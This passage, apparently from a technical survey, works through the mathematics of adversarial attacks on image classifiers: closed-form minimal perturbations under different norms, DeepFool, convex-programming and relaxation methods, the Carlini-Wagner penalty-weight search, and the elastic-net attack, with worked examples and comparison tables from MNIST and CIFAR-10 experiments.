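The search can be split into convex problems. The complement is a union of half-spaces, one for each wrong class k, in which z_k is at least z_y. The attacker finds the smallest perturbation that reaches each half-space and keeps the smallest of these. Each problem only requires z_k to reach z_y, because the label is still wrong if a third class scores higher than both. With ten classes, there are nine convex problems, each with one linear constraint. A targeted attack has to satisfy nine constraints at once and generally needs a numerical solver.

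### The distance in closed form

A problem with a single linear constraint has an explicit solution. Suppose a perturbation δ changes the margin from m to m − wᵀδ, where wᵀδ stands for w₁δ₁ + … + w_nδ_n and w is the difference between the weights of the two classes. The attack succeeds when wᵀδ is at least m. The dual norm of w is the largest reduction in the margin that a perturbation of size 1 can achieve:

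‖w‖_* = max wᵀδ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1

A perturbation of size s lowers the margin by at most s‖w‖_*, and in the best direction by exactly that much. The smallest size that succeeds is therefore

distance = m / ‖w‖_*

The L2 norm is its own dual, while L1 and L∞ are dual to each other. With weights (3, 4) and a margin of 2, the distances are:

| Distance measured in | Dual norm of (3, 4) | Smallest distance | Perturbation |
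|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 5 | 0.4 | (0.24, 0.32) |
| L∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | 0.286 | (0.286, 0.286) |
| L1 | max(3, 4) = 4 | 0.5 | (0, 0.5) |

The L2 solution changes each input in proportion to its weight. The L∞ solution changes every input by the same amount, and the L1 solution puts the whole change on the input with the largest weight. The L∞ distance can become very small in high dimensions, because its dual norm adds up the absolute values of all the weights. With 784 weights of ±0.1, one for each pixel of an MNIST image, a margin of 2 disappears when every pixel changes by 0.026.

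The formula also gives the distance of 1/√2 from the previous section's linear example, where the margin was 1 and the weights were (1, 1). It agrees with Finlay and Oberman's lower bound, m/L, which is exact for two linear classes because the margin's steepest slope is the same everywhere.

The fixed-budget search also has an explicit solution, at least with two classes. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves that the worst perturbation within a budget ε lowers the margin of a linear classifier by exactly ε‖w‖_*, for any convex loss that never increases with the margin. This is because perturbations within the budget can move the classifier's score anywhere in an interval, and a convex function on an interval is largest at one of the ends. With the weights above and an L2 budget of 0.3, the margin falls from 2 to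 0.5, so the classifier is still right.

These formulas all ignore the box. Suppose the second pixel in the example can rise by only 0.3 before it reaches its maximum. The L1 solution, (0, 0.5), is then invalid, and clipping it to (0, 0.3) leaves a margin of 0.8, so the attack fails. The best valid perturbation is about (0.27, 0.3), with an L1 size of 0.57. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) criticises earlier attacks for clipping in this way and instead includes the box as a constraint in the problem. The problem remains convex, and for L1 and L∞ it is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Solving it for each wrong class and keeping the smallest result gives the exact minimum for a linear classifier.

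A linear classifier can be about as hard to fool as a deep network, even though the search for adversarial perturbations is easier. In the MNIST experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, the average distortion that reduced accuracy to zero was 0.062 per pixel for a linear classifier with little weight decay (a training penalty on large weights), and between 0.058 and 0.086 for the deeper networks. Stronger weight decay raised the distortion needed for the linear classifier to 0.1 and then 0.14, but also raised its test error from 7.4% to 9.4% and then 20%. Ribeiro and colleagues cite linear models as a counterexample to the idea that deep networks are vulnerable because they are nonlinear.

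### Replacing the network with its tangent

For a deep network, the worst-case perturbation generally can't be written in closed form. *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (Cao, Rizk and colleagues, 2023) uses exact worst-case perturbations where a convex loss allows it, and a first-order approximation otherwise. The approximation replaces the loss near x with its tangent, which is linear in the perturbation, so the results for linear classifiers apply again.

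Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming*, work this out for the untargeted margin. Let m(x) be the margin and g its gradient at x. They first ask for a perturbation that satisfies two conditions:

m(x) + gᵀδ < 0 and ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε

Both conditions are convex, but they may contradict each other. Within the budget, gᵀδ can fall to −ε‖g‖_q at the lowest, where q = p/(p − 1) gives the dual norm. The problem therefore has no solution if

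ε‖g‖_q < m(x)

For example, with a margin of 2, a gradient of L2 norm 5 and a budget of 0.3, the linear approximation of the margin can fall by at most 1.5, so it cannot reach zero within the budget. Balda and colleagues avoid this contradiction by keeping one condition as a constraint and optimising the other, which gives two convex programs.

The first program keeps the budget and makes the linearised margin as low as possible. Its solution, for each input i, is

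δ_i = −ε · sign(g_i) · |g_i|^(q−1) / ‖g‖_q^(q−1)

For L∞, q is 1 and this reduces to δ = −ε · sign(g), so every pixel changes by the full ε. Replacing the margin with the negative of the training loss gives the fast gradient sign method, the single-step attack from the previous section.

The second program keeps the condition on the label and minimises the size of the perturbation:

minimise ‖δ‖_p subject to m(x) + gᵀδ ≤ 0

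The solution points in the same direction, but its length is m(x)/‖g‖_q, as in the closed form for linear classifiers. This is one step of DeepFool, apart from the choice of rival class. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (Balda, Behboodi and Mathar, 2018), the longer version of the work, prints the solution with ‖g‖_q raised to the power q − 1 in the denominator, where the power should be q. As printed, the L2 perturbation in the example would have length 2, five times what the tangent requires.

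Balda and colleagues take m(x)/‖g‖_q as the minimum size of an adversarial perturbation. That is correct for the tangent, but for the network the ratio is an estimate that can be too large or too small. For example, if the margin is 1 − δ − δ², the tangent at zero gives a distance of 1, but the attack succeeds at 0.62.

Their measurements give some idea of how good the estimate is. They averaged the ratio over test images for four networks, with distances in L∞, and set it beside the average size of DeepFool's perturbations relative to the image:

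| Network | Tangent estimate | DeepFool | Budget at which DeepFool fools over 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 0.034 | 0.036 | 0.076 |
| LeNet-5 (MNIST) | 0.061 | 0.077 | 0.164 |
| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.018 |
| DenseNet, 40 layers (CIFAR-10) | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.010 |

All three measures rank the networks in the same order. On MNIST the tangent estimate is close to DeepFool's distance, but on the two CIFAR-10 networks it is a third as large. The first two columns are only roughly comparable because DeepFool's figure is divided by the largest pixel value, though that value is usually near 1. A single tangent thus seems good enough to compare networks but poor at measuring the distance for the deeper ones.

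Balda and colleagues measured attack strength by the fooling ratio, the share of correctly classified images that the attack gets misclassified, at a range of L∞ budgets. They report that one step on the margin beat the fast gradient sign method. A variant that takes less computation and only lowers the true class's score performed about as well as that method. Splitting the budget over several steps, with a new tangent at each, improved the results further and beat DeepFool. According to the longer version of the paper, it also beat projected gradient descent. The gap between one step and several was small on some networks. The comparison with DeepFool is a little unfair, because DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes instead of using up a budget.

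Linearising a network does not make every attack easy. The longer version also covers networks that output an image, such as one that adds colour to black-and-white photographs. These networks have no label to change, so the attacker tries to move the output as far as possible. After linearisation, the attacker maximises ‖Jδ‖₂, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. This function is convex, but maximising a convex function is not a convex problem. With an L2 budget, the problem still has an exact solution, which lies along the leading eigenvector of JᵀJ. With an L1 budget, the best perturbation changes a single input. With an L∞ budget, the problem is NP-hard.

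### DeepFool and the repeated tangent

DeepFool, the attack of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, corrects for the error in a linear approximation by recomputing it after each step. At the current input, it linearizes the true class's lead in score over each wrong class, then divides each lead by the dual norm of its gradient to estimate the distance to that class's decision boundary. It takes the shortest step that would make the closest class's score equal the true class's under the approximation, and repeats until the label changes.

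The choice of class matters because the runner-up is not always the closest. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the runner-up was 2/5 = 0.4 away and the third class 3/10 = 0.3 away. The program of Balda and colleagues linearises the margin, which depends only on the runner-up, so it would step towards the runner-up instead of the closer third class. DeepFool computes a gradient for each class it considers, which takes more computation when there are many classes.

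With a single input variable, DeepFool is Newton's method for finding the zero of a function. For example, the margin 1 − 2δ + 0.75δ² reaches zero at δ = 2/3. Starting from δ = 0, the first three tangents reach zero at 0.5, 0.65 and 0.6665, approaching the boundary without crossing it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore multiply the final perturbation by 1.02, which here gives 0.68 and a wrong label.

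If the margin curves the other way, DeepFool can overshoot. With the margin 1 − δ − δ², the first step leads to δ = 1. The label has changed there, so the algorithm stops, although δ = 0.62 would have been enough. In the penalty form, the distance penalty pulls the perturbation back towards the original input, but DeepFool has no equivalent.

Another problem with many inputs is that each step is the shortest from the current point, not from the original. The shortest L2 perturbation to a smooth boundary meets it at a right angle, unless the box constraint interferes. If the path bends, the total perturbation may meet the boundary at another angle, in which case a shorter one exists nearby. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is greedy and may not find the optimum. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) likewise calls it a heuristic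 that is very effective but has no guarantee.

In practice it did slightly better than the penalty search of Szegedy and colleagues, and much faster. The distances below are L2 lengths relative to the length of the image, averaged over the test set:

| Network | DeepFool | Time | Penalty search | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 0.20 | 0.11 s | 0.25 | over 4 s |
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 0.11 | 0.05 s | 0.12 | over 2 s |
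| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 0.023 | 1.1 s | 0.024 | over 50 s |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 0.030 | 0.22 s | 0.039 | over 7 s |

Both results are upper bounds, so the shorter one is the better estimate. DeepFool is greedy, yet it found a shorter perturbation than the penalty search, which explicitly minimises distance. One likely reason is that the penalty search used cross-entropy, which can lengthen the perturbation even when descent works perfectly. These results therefore do not show that DeepFool would do better than a penalty search that used the hinge on the margin.

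### Freezing the on/off pattern

A tangent is usually only an approximation, but for networks of rectified linear units it is exact over a whole region. Each unit is either on, and passes its input through, or off, and outputs zero. As long as no unit switches, the logits are an affine function of the pixels. Zhang, Liu and colleagues, in *Generation of Low Distortion Adversarial Attacks via Convex Programming*, build a targeted attack on this fact. With x₀ as the original image and x_k as the result of round k, the attack runs as follows:

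1. Feed x_k through the network and record which units are on. The first round uses x₀.
2. Fix this pattern, which turns the network into an affine function.
3. Solve the convex problem of minimising ‖x − x₀‖_p + λ‖x − x_k‖₂, subject to the box and to the condition that the target has the highest logit in the affine network.
4. Record the pattern at the solution. If it has changed, go back to step 2 with the new pattern. If it has not, stop.

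For example, take one input and the margin

m(δ) = 1 − δ − 3 relu(δ − 0.2) − 10 relu(−δ − 0.1)

Both units are off at δ = 0, so the frozen margin is 1 − δ, and with λ = 0 the solution is δ = 1. At δ = 1 the first unit is on, so the frozen margin becomes 1.6 − 4δ and the new solution is δ = 0.4. The first unit is still on and the second still off, so the algorithm stops. DeepFool would have stopped at δ = 1, because the label is already wrong there. Zhang and colleagues' program improves on that because it measures the distance from the original input in every round.

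A stable pattern guarantees that the attack works. The frozen network and the real one compute the same values at every layer for any input that has the frozen pattern. If the solution has that pattern, its logits in the convex problem are therefore the real logits, and the target has the highest one. Before the pattern settles, the attack may fail, because the solution may lie where the frozen network gives the wrong logits.

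The guarantee does not cover distance. In the example, the closest misclassified input is at δ = −0.22, where the second unit is on. That unit is off in every round, so the frozen problems omit it. The pattern at δ = 0.4 is stable and the attack is valid, but the perturbation is almost twice as large as necessary.

The weight λ (which is unrelated to c) penalises distance from the previous round's solution, to stop the patterns from changing back and forth. If λ is too large, it adds another source of error by holding the search in place. With λ above 1, the second round of the example would stay at δ = 1. Zhang and colleagues start with a small λ and raise it until the pattern settles, then try to lower it from that solution. They could always find a value that worked in their experiments, but they do not prove that one exists.

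They tested the attack on a fully connected network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units, using 500 images from each dataset and all nine wrong labels for each image. Their attack and the Carlini-Wagner attack both succeeded every time. The average distances were:

| Dataset and distance | Carlini-Wagner | Iterated convex program |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.648 | 0.645 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 0.0181 | 0.0149 |
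| MNIST, L∞ | 0.117 | 0.114 |

In L2 there is practically no difference between the convex program and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which suggests that gradient descent on the non-convex penalty form already found solutions about as good as a convex solver could. The 18% improvement in L∞ on CIFAR-10 is substantial, but the Carlini-Wagner attack may not have been at its best there. For the easiest target class, its average L∞ distance was 0.0051, compared with 0.0046 for a simple iterated gradient attack and 0.0035 for the convex program.

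Zhang and colleagues report that their program matched the Carlini-Wagner attack's L∞ distances on CIFAR-10 in a third of the running time, and needed twice the time to achieve the full 18%. It also succeeded every time against defensive distillation, as expected, because it compares logits directly without computing a softmax.

It is unclear how far these results carry over to larger networks. The CIFAR-10 network classified only 57% of test images correctly, and each round requires solving a convex problem with a variable for every pixel and every unit. On MNIST, the gain in L∞ was under 3%, compared with about 12% for the exact verifier described earlier on another small network. The convex program may therefore leave much of the gap to the true minimum unclosed.

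### Relaxations that certify a lower bound

Convex problems can also show that no attack exists. Instead of fixing each unit as on or off, a verifier allows it a convex set of outputs that includes the correct one. The resulting problem covers everything the network can do within a given distance, along with some things it cannot. If the lowest margin in this larger problem is still positive, no perturbation within that distance can succeed. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers have used linear, quadratic and semidefinite programs for such certificates. (They call their own frozen program a relaxation too, but it does not enclose the real network, so it certifies nothing.)

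The usual convex relaxation of a rectified linear unit is a triangle. If the unit's input u lies between −ε and ε, its output is at least 0, at least u, and at most (u + ε)/2, the straight line between the outputs at the two ends. These three bounds form the triangle. At u = 0 the real output is 0, but the triangle allows any value from 0 to ε/2.

A network with two units shows the effect. Let its margin be

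m(δ) = 1 − 3 relu(δ) + 6 relu(δ − 0.3)

The lowest value of the margin is 0.1, at δ = 0.3, so no perturbation of any size succeeds. To find the lowest margin, the verifier takes the first unit's output as high as the triangle allows and the second's as low as possible. For budgets of 0.3 or more, the lowest relaxed margin is also at δ = 0.3, where it equals 0.55 − 1.5ε. This is positive only when ε is below about 0.37, so the verifier can certify no distance beyond that, although the true distance is infinite.

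With a budget of 0.4, the relaxed problem has a solution with a negative margin at δ = 0.3, but the real network still classifies that input correctly. The negative margin depends on an output of 0.35 from the first unit, whose real output is 0.3. Small errors of this kind can build up from layer to layer, which helps explain why the certified distances described earlier fell so far short of the attack distances.

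A lower bound is easier to judge when compared with an upper bound from an attack. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* proves its lower bounds by a separate theorem and uses the box-constrained attack to check how tight they are. Occasionally a relaxation can supply both bounds. If the closest solution of the relaxed problem also fools the real network, its distance is both a lower and an upper bound, so it is the exact minimum.

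## Setting the weight between loss and distance

If the penalty weight c is too small, the search stops short of the decision boundary. When c is too large, the first steps largely ignore the distance, so the search may end too far from the original input. Carlini and Wagner saw both effects on MNIST when they ran their attack using the hinge on the logit margin, with values of c from 0.01 to 100. The attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. It always succeeded when c was above 1, but the perturbations were longer.

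They therefore recommend the smallest c that succeeds. To check this rule, they compared its perturbation with the shortest one they found at any c. It was within 5% of the shortest 70% of the time and within 30% of it 98% of the time. (The comparison only tests the choice of c, since even the best c may give a perturbation longer than the true minimum.)

### How attacks search for c

An attacker has to find the smallest working c by trial, and each trial is a full minimisation of the objective. Szegedy and colleagues used a line search to find what they describe as the minimum constant at which the attack succeeds. But their constant multiplies the distance, so its smallest value would give the longest perturbation. They presumably meant the largest constant that succeeds, which corresponds to the smallest c.

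Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, set out a search of this kind step by step:

1. Start from a very small value ε. Double c and minimise the objective, and repeat until the classifier outputs the target label.
2. Take this c as the upper bound and 0 as the lower bound. (With c = 0 the attack always fails, because the perturbation shrinks to nothing.)
3. Minimise the objective at the midpoint. If the attack succeeds, keep the perturbation and make the midpoint the new upper bound. If it fails, make the midpoint the new lower bound.
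4. Repeat step 3 until the bounds are less than ε apart.

Suppose the smallest working c is 0.5 and ε is 0.001. Doubling reaches 0.512 after nine minimisations, and narrowing the interval takes ten more. One of the 19 is largely wasted because the first midpoint, 0.256, already failed during the doubling. Tabacof and Valle limit each minimisation to 150 iterations of L-BFGS and speed up convergence by starting from the previous perturbation.

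The code for the L2 attack, *l2_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016), changes c in larger steps at first. It starts at c = 0.001, multiplies c by 10 after each failure until a run succeeds, and then tries midpoints, for nine runs in all. If the smallest working c is again 0.5, then 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 fail, 1 succeeds, and the other five runs try 0.55, 0.325, 0.4375, 0.494 and 0.522. Each run starts again from the original image and takes 10,000 steps of Adam, so one image needs 90,000 gradient computations. A run succeeds if any of its perturbations gave the target label, and the code returns the shortest successful perturbation from all nine runs.

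For L0 and L∞, Carlini and Wagner only double c until a run succeeds, so their final c may be almost twice the smallest value that works. Their L0 code, *l0 attack*, stops when c passes two million.

Binary search assumes that if one c succeeds, every larger c succeeds too. This is true of a perfect optimiser when success means a loss of zero or less. Let δ₁ minimise the objective at c₁, and δ₂ at a larger weight c₂. Then

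D(δ₁) + c₁f(δ₁) ≤ D(δ₂) + c₁f(δ₂)

D(δ₂) + c₂f(δ₂) ≤ D(δ₁) + c₂f(δ₁)

where f(δ) is short for the loss at x + δ. Adding the two lines and cancelling leaves (c₂ − c₁)(f(δ₂) − f(δ₁)) ≤ 0, so the loss cannot rise as c grows. Gradient descent gives no such guarantee, because at a larger c it may end in a different local minimum. A chance failure at a midpoint then sends the search towards higher values, even if a lower one would have worked.

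Some of the computation is a precaution, since Carlini and Wagner report that Adam converges to 95% of the optimum within 1,000 steps 92% of the time. Software libraries often do less. MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.carlini_wagner* defaults to five search steps of up to 1,000 iterations each. Torchattacks, a library for PyTorch, omits the search over c because it takes too long, and by default runs 50 steps with c = 1. The default number of gradient steps differs by a factor of up to 1,800 across all three implementations of the Carlini-Wagner attack, so a robustness figure means little without the settings.

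A fixed c of 1 would probably have worked on the MNIST network in Carlini and Wagner's sweep, but it is risky elsewhere. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier evidence that the best weight varies by orders of magnitude across inputs and models. The full search for c takes so many iterations that the Carlini-Wagner attack is impractical for training robust models, according to *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, 2019).

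### Exact and inexact penalties

Some losses require the attacker to choose c more precisely than others. In the one-dimensional example from the first section, the margin is 1 − 2δ, so the closest successful input is at δ = 0.5. For each of three losses, the table lists the δ that minimises δ² plus c times the loss.

| c | Hinge | Squared hinge | Softplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
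| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.488 | 1.41 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.499 | 2.36 |

The hinge gives exactly 0.5 for every c of 0.5 or more, because it keeps its slope of 2 up to the boundary and is flat beyond it. A penalty is exact if, as here, some finite weight reproduces the solution of the constrained problem.

The squared hinge is inexact. It falls with a slope of 4(1 − 2δ), which shrinks to zero at the boundary, where δ² still has a positive slope. The search therefore stops short of the boundary by a margin of 1/(1 + 4c), so the attack fails at every c, though the margin shrinks as c grows. *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions* (Dolgopolik, 2018) shows that smooth penalties are generally inexact. A smooth loss that is zero for every successful input and positive for the rest has zero slope at the boundary.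 The closest successful input can then minimise the whole objective only if the distance penalty also has zero slope there, and a squared distance has zero slope only at the original input.

Raising c brings the solution closer to the boundary, but *The Unified Separation Condition* (2026) notes that it also makes the problem more ill-conditioned, which slows gradient methods. With c = 100, the second derivative in the example is 802 just before the boundary and 2 just after it.

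Softplus errs in the other direction because, with two classes, it is the cross-entropy, which keeps falling after the attack has succeeded. Only c = 1 gives the shortest successful perturbation, and at c = 10 the perturbation is almost three times as long as necessary.

Dolgopolik also proves a test for exactness near a given solution. A failing input close to the solution may have a smaller distance penalty than the solution, but it has a positive loss. The penalty is exact if the saving in distance, divided by the loss, stays bounded as such inputs approach the solution, and the limit of the largest ratios is the smallest weight that works. For the hinge in the example, the ratio is

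(0.25 − δ²) / (1 − 2δ) = (0.5 + δ) / 2

which tends to 0.5, the threshold in the table. For the squared hinge, the denominator is (1 − 2δ)² and the ratio grows without limit.

### The weight as a Lagrange multiplier

The threshold of 0.5 is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the smallest squared distance rises as the attacker requires the target to lead by more. If the target must lead by a small amount s, the constraint becomes 1 − 2δ ≤ −s, the solution is δ = (1 + s)/2, and the squared distance is (1 + s)²/4. Its derivative at s = 0 is 0.5, so near the boundary the squared distance grows by about half the increase in the required lead. If c is below 0.5, leaving the target slightly behind adds less to the objective than the extra distance needed to close the gap.

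Zhou and Lange (2011), in *A Path Algorithm for Constrained Estimation*, state the general rule that the weight on a hinge penalty should exceed the largest Lagrange multiplier. With such a weight, the penalised problem has the same minima as the constrained one if the objective and constraints are convex and some point satisfies every inequality strictly (Slater's condition). Without convexity, such a weight makes the constrained solution a local minimum of the penalised problem, given some conditions on first and second derivatives.

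Zhou and Lange's analysis also explains why the hinge works for such a wide range of c. At the solution, the multiplier equals c times the slope of the hinge, which can take any value between 0 and 1 at the corner. When c is 5, a slope of 0.1 gives the required multiplier of 0.5. Softplus has only one slope at the boundary, 1/2, so c has to be exactly twice the multiplier.

For a linear classifier with margin m and weight difference w, the smallest L2 distance is m/‖w‖₂. The multiplier is the derivative of the distance penalty with respect to m:

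- with a squared penalty, 2m / ‖w‖₂²
- with an unsquared penalty, 1 / ‖w‖₂

With the squared penalty, an input with twice the margin needs twice the c. With either penalty, a network whose logits change faster with the pixels needs a smaller c. This is partly why no single weight suits every input and model. The unsquared norm removes the dependence on the margin, but on a linear classifier the search stays at the original input until c passes the threshold.

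### Does some c always give the closest input?

Carlini and Wagner call the penalty form equivalent to the constrained problem, in the sense that some c > 0 gives both the same optimal solution. This is true of a convex loss that is negative for some valid input, and c is then the Lagrange multiplier. But it can be false of a non-convex loss. Let σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)), and take

f(δ) = 1 − σ(20(δ − 1))

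In a two-class problem, this could be the probability of the class that the attacker wants to avoid. The attack first succeeds at δ = 1, where f is 1/2. (Subtracting 1/2 from f would meet Carlini and Wagner's condition on the loss and leave every minimum where it was.)

For small c, the minimum of δ² + c · f(δ) is almost exactly at δ = 0. When c reaches about 1.37, the minimum jumps to about 1.12, and it moves further out as c grows, to 1.22 at c = 10. It never lands on 1, as a comparison of three points shows:

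| δ | Value of the objective |
|---|---|
| 0 | c |
| 1 | 1 + 0.5c |
| 1.12 | about 1.25 + 0.08c |

The objective is lower at the boundary than at the original input only if c is above 2, and lower at the boundary than at δ = 1.12 only if c is below about 0.6. No c satisfies both conditions, so even a perfect optimiser would never return the closest successful input. At c = 0.4, the slopes of the two terms cancel at the boundary and the Lagrange condition holds, but the boundary is only a local minimum, with an objective of 1.2 compared with 0.4 at the original input.

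Clipping the loss to max(f(δ) − 1/2, 0) solves this problem. The objective is then 1 at the boundary for every c and about c/2 at the original input. Once c exceeds about 2, the minimum is exactly at δ = 1, although the loss is still not convex.

The same argument applies to any loss that is zero for every successful input and positive for the others, including the hinge on a network's margin. If the global minimum at some c is a successful input, no other successful input is closer, because a closer one would also have zero loss and therefore a lower objective. Whether any finite c makes the global minimum a successful input is a separate question.

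One sufficient condition is that the loss rises at least in proportion to the distance from the nearest success. Suppose that, for some a > 0, the loss of every valid input is at least a times its distance to the nearest valid successful input, and that the distance penalty is the norm itself. Let δ* be the shortest successful perturbation. For any c above 1/a, the triangle inequality gives

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ) ≥ ‖δ‖ + (distance from x + δ to the nearest success) ≥ ‖δ*‖

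If an input fails, the first inequality is strict, so only a successful input can be the global minimum. The hinge is then globally exact, which *Smooth exact penalty functions II* (2018) defines as having the same global solutions as the constrained problem for every sufficiently large weight. Squared norms also work, with a different threshold, because their slope is bounded inside the box. The general conditions for exactness in *A Unified Regularity Condition for Optimal Control* (2026) include a similar limit on how fast the objective can change.

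A network of rectified linear units meets the condition if any valid input succeeds, because its margin consists of finitely many linear pieces and so cannot flatten out gradually as it approaches zero. A margin of (1 − δ)³ does flatten out, and the hinge on it stops short of success at every c, much as the squared hinge did. Carlini and Wagner's claim is therefore right for the loss they chose on the networks they mostly studied, but the required c may be very large.

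### When descent misses the minimum

Exactness concerns the location of the global minimum, which gradient descent may never reach. In the sigmoid example, the slope of the loss at the original input is only about 4 × 10⁻⁸. A descent that starts there with small steps stays within about 0.05 of the original until c reaches roughly 890,000, and then ends at about 1.77. A perfect optimiser would succeed at c = 1.37 with a perturbation 12% longer than necessary. The penalty form causes that 12%, and gradient descent causes the rest.

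Clipping the loss makes the penalty exact, but this is of little use to an attacker because the loss still has no usable slope at the original input, so the descent gets stuck. The clipped loss is an instance of max(0.5 − p_t, 0), which failed on nearly half of the images in the test of seven losses.

The hinge on the logit margin has a better slope, but descent can still get stuck at a minimum that violates the constraint, as it did at δ = 0.4 in the previous section's rectified-linear example. Dolgopolik treats such minima as a separate problem of great practical importance.

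The optimiser must also have affected the results of Carlini and Wagner's sweep. With a perfect optimiser and the hinge, every c that succeeds gives the same distance, so the perturbations should not have grown longer above c = 1. The smallest working c should also have given the same distance as the best c every time, but it came within 5% of that distance only 70% of the time.

Overshooting is one possible cause. In the first example, with the hinge, c = 100 and plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.01, the first step jumps from δ = 0 to δ = 2. After that, δ shrinks by 2% per step, takes 69 steps to recross the boundary at 0.5, and then jumps out again. If the attacker keeps the last perturbation, the result depends on when the run ends. Keeping the shortest successful one, as Carlini's code does, gives 0.506 by the time the search first recrosses the boundary.

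With many pixels, this safeguard does not help a search that has crossed the boundary in the wrong place. Carlini and Wagner therefore suggest running the descent again from random points that are no further from the original image than the closest adversarial example found so far. But random restarts helped little in the later comparison with exact distances on a small network.

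## Norm penalties and the valid input range

The penalty weight c sets how much distance counts, and the norm determines which pixels the search changes. L2 favours small changes to many pixels, L1 and L0 favour changes to a few, and L∞ permits equal changes to all of them. Only the squared L2 norm has a gradient that suits ordinary gradient descent without modification.

### L2 and its square

The gradient of ‖δ‖₂² is 2δ, so the penalty pulls each pixel towards its original value in proportion to how far the pixel has moved. Increasing a pixel's change from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.01 to the penalty, while increasing it from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.19. The search therefore spreads the perturbation over many pixels.

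The plain norm ranks perturbations in the same order as its square, so the closest successful input is the same for both. The path to it differs because the gradient of the plain norm, δ/‖δ‖₂, has length 1 everywhere except at the original input, where it is undefined. For the earlier linear classifier with margin 2 − 3δ₁ − 4δ₂ and the hinge loss, the search with the squared norm settles at (1.5c, 2c) until c reaches 0.16, where it meets the boundary at (0.24, 0.32). With the plain norm, the search stays at the original input for every c below 0.2 and moves to (0.24, 0.32) for every c above 0.2.

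On a network, a partial move can help because it may reach a point where the loss is steeper. The squared norm also shrinks an overly large perturbation faster, since at a length of 3 its slope is 6, compared with 1 for the plain norm. Carlini and Wagner write their general objective with a plain norm but use the square in their L2 attack.

### L1 and the shrink-and-threshold step

The L1 norm grows at the same rate however large the change already is. Its derivative with respect to each entry of the perturbation is 1 if the entry is positive and −1 if it is negative, and the norm has a corner at zero. An entry stays at exactly zero unless the slope of the rest of the objective there is steeper than the L1 weight, which leaves many pixels unchanged.

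L1 is the standard convex substitute for L0. If a single pixel changes by δ, its L0 count is 0 when δ = 0 and 1 otherwise. For δ between −1 and 1, a convex function that never exceeds this count can be at most |δ|, because it is at most 0 at δ = 0 and at most 1 at δ = ±1. L1 is therefore the closest convex approximation to L0 from below for changes of up to 1.

Plain gradient descent handles the corner badly. With an L1 weight of 1, a step size of 0.1 and no other slope, an entry of 0.03 moves to −0.07, then back to 0.03, and never reaches zero. The remedy is to treat the L1 term exactly and approximate only the smooth rest of the objective, g. Near the current δ, replace g by its tangent plus a term that discourages long steps, and choose the next perturbation u to minimise

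g(δ) + ∇g(δ)ᵀ(u − δ) + ‖u − δ‖₂² / (2α) + β‖u‖₁

where α is the step size and β the L1 weight. Let v = δ − α∇g(δ), the point that an ordinary gradient step would reach. Completing the square and multiplying by α leaves a separate problem for each entry, apart from a constant:

minimise ½(u_i − v_i)² + αβ|u_i|

For positive u_i the derivative is u_i − v_i + αβ, which is zero at u_i = v_i − αβ. That solution is valid only if v_i exceeds αβ. The negative side is a mirror image, and in between the minimum is at zero. The step therefore shrinks every entry of v by αβ and sets to zero any entry smaller than that:

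u_i = sign(v_i) · max(|v_i| − αβ, 0)

Suppose δ = (0.2, −0.1, 0), the gradient of g is (−1, 0.2, −0.4), α = 0.1 and β = 1. The threshold is 0.1.

| | First entry | Second entry | Third entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current δ | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0 |
| After the gradient step (v) | 0.3 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| After shrinking and thresholding | 0.2 | −0.02 | 0 |

The first entry does not change because its slope in g balances β. The second shrinks towards zero, even though this raises g, because its slope of 0.2 is less than β. The third stays at zero because its slope of 0.4 is also less than β.

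### The elastic-net attack

Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, built an attack on this step. Its name stands for "elastic-net attacks to deep neural networks", and an elastic net is a penalty that combines L1 with squared L2:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The loss f is the hinge on the logit margin with the confidence parameter κ. With β = 0, the objective is that of Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. The squared term breaks ties between perturbations with the same L1 penalty. If two pixels have equal weights in a linear classifier, increasing one by 0.5 has the same effect on the output and the same L1 penalty as increasing each by 0.25, but the squared term is 0.25 for the first change and 0.125 for the second.

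For each c, the attack runs as follows, with x₀ as the original image:

1. Set both the current image x_k and an auxiliary image y_k to x₀.
2. From y_k, take a gradient step on c · f + ‖δ‖₂². Shrink and threshold the change from x₀, then clip to the range 0 to 1. The result is x_{k+1}.
3. Add momentum by setting y_{k+1} = x_{k+1} + (k/(k + 3)) · (x_{k+1} − x_k), and return to step 2.
4. After 1,000 iterations, choose from all the images that received the target label. The elastic-net rule takes the one with the lowest β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂², and the L1 rule takes the one with the lowest ‖δ‖₁.

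The search over c takes nine runs, as in Carlini's code. Applying the threshold and then clipping to the valid input range gives the exact solution here, because each entry has its own one-dimensional convex problem.

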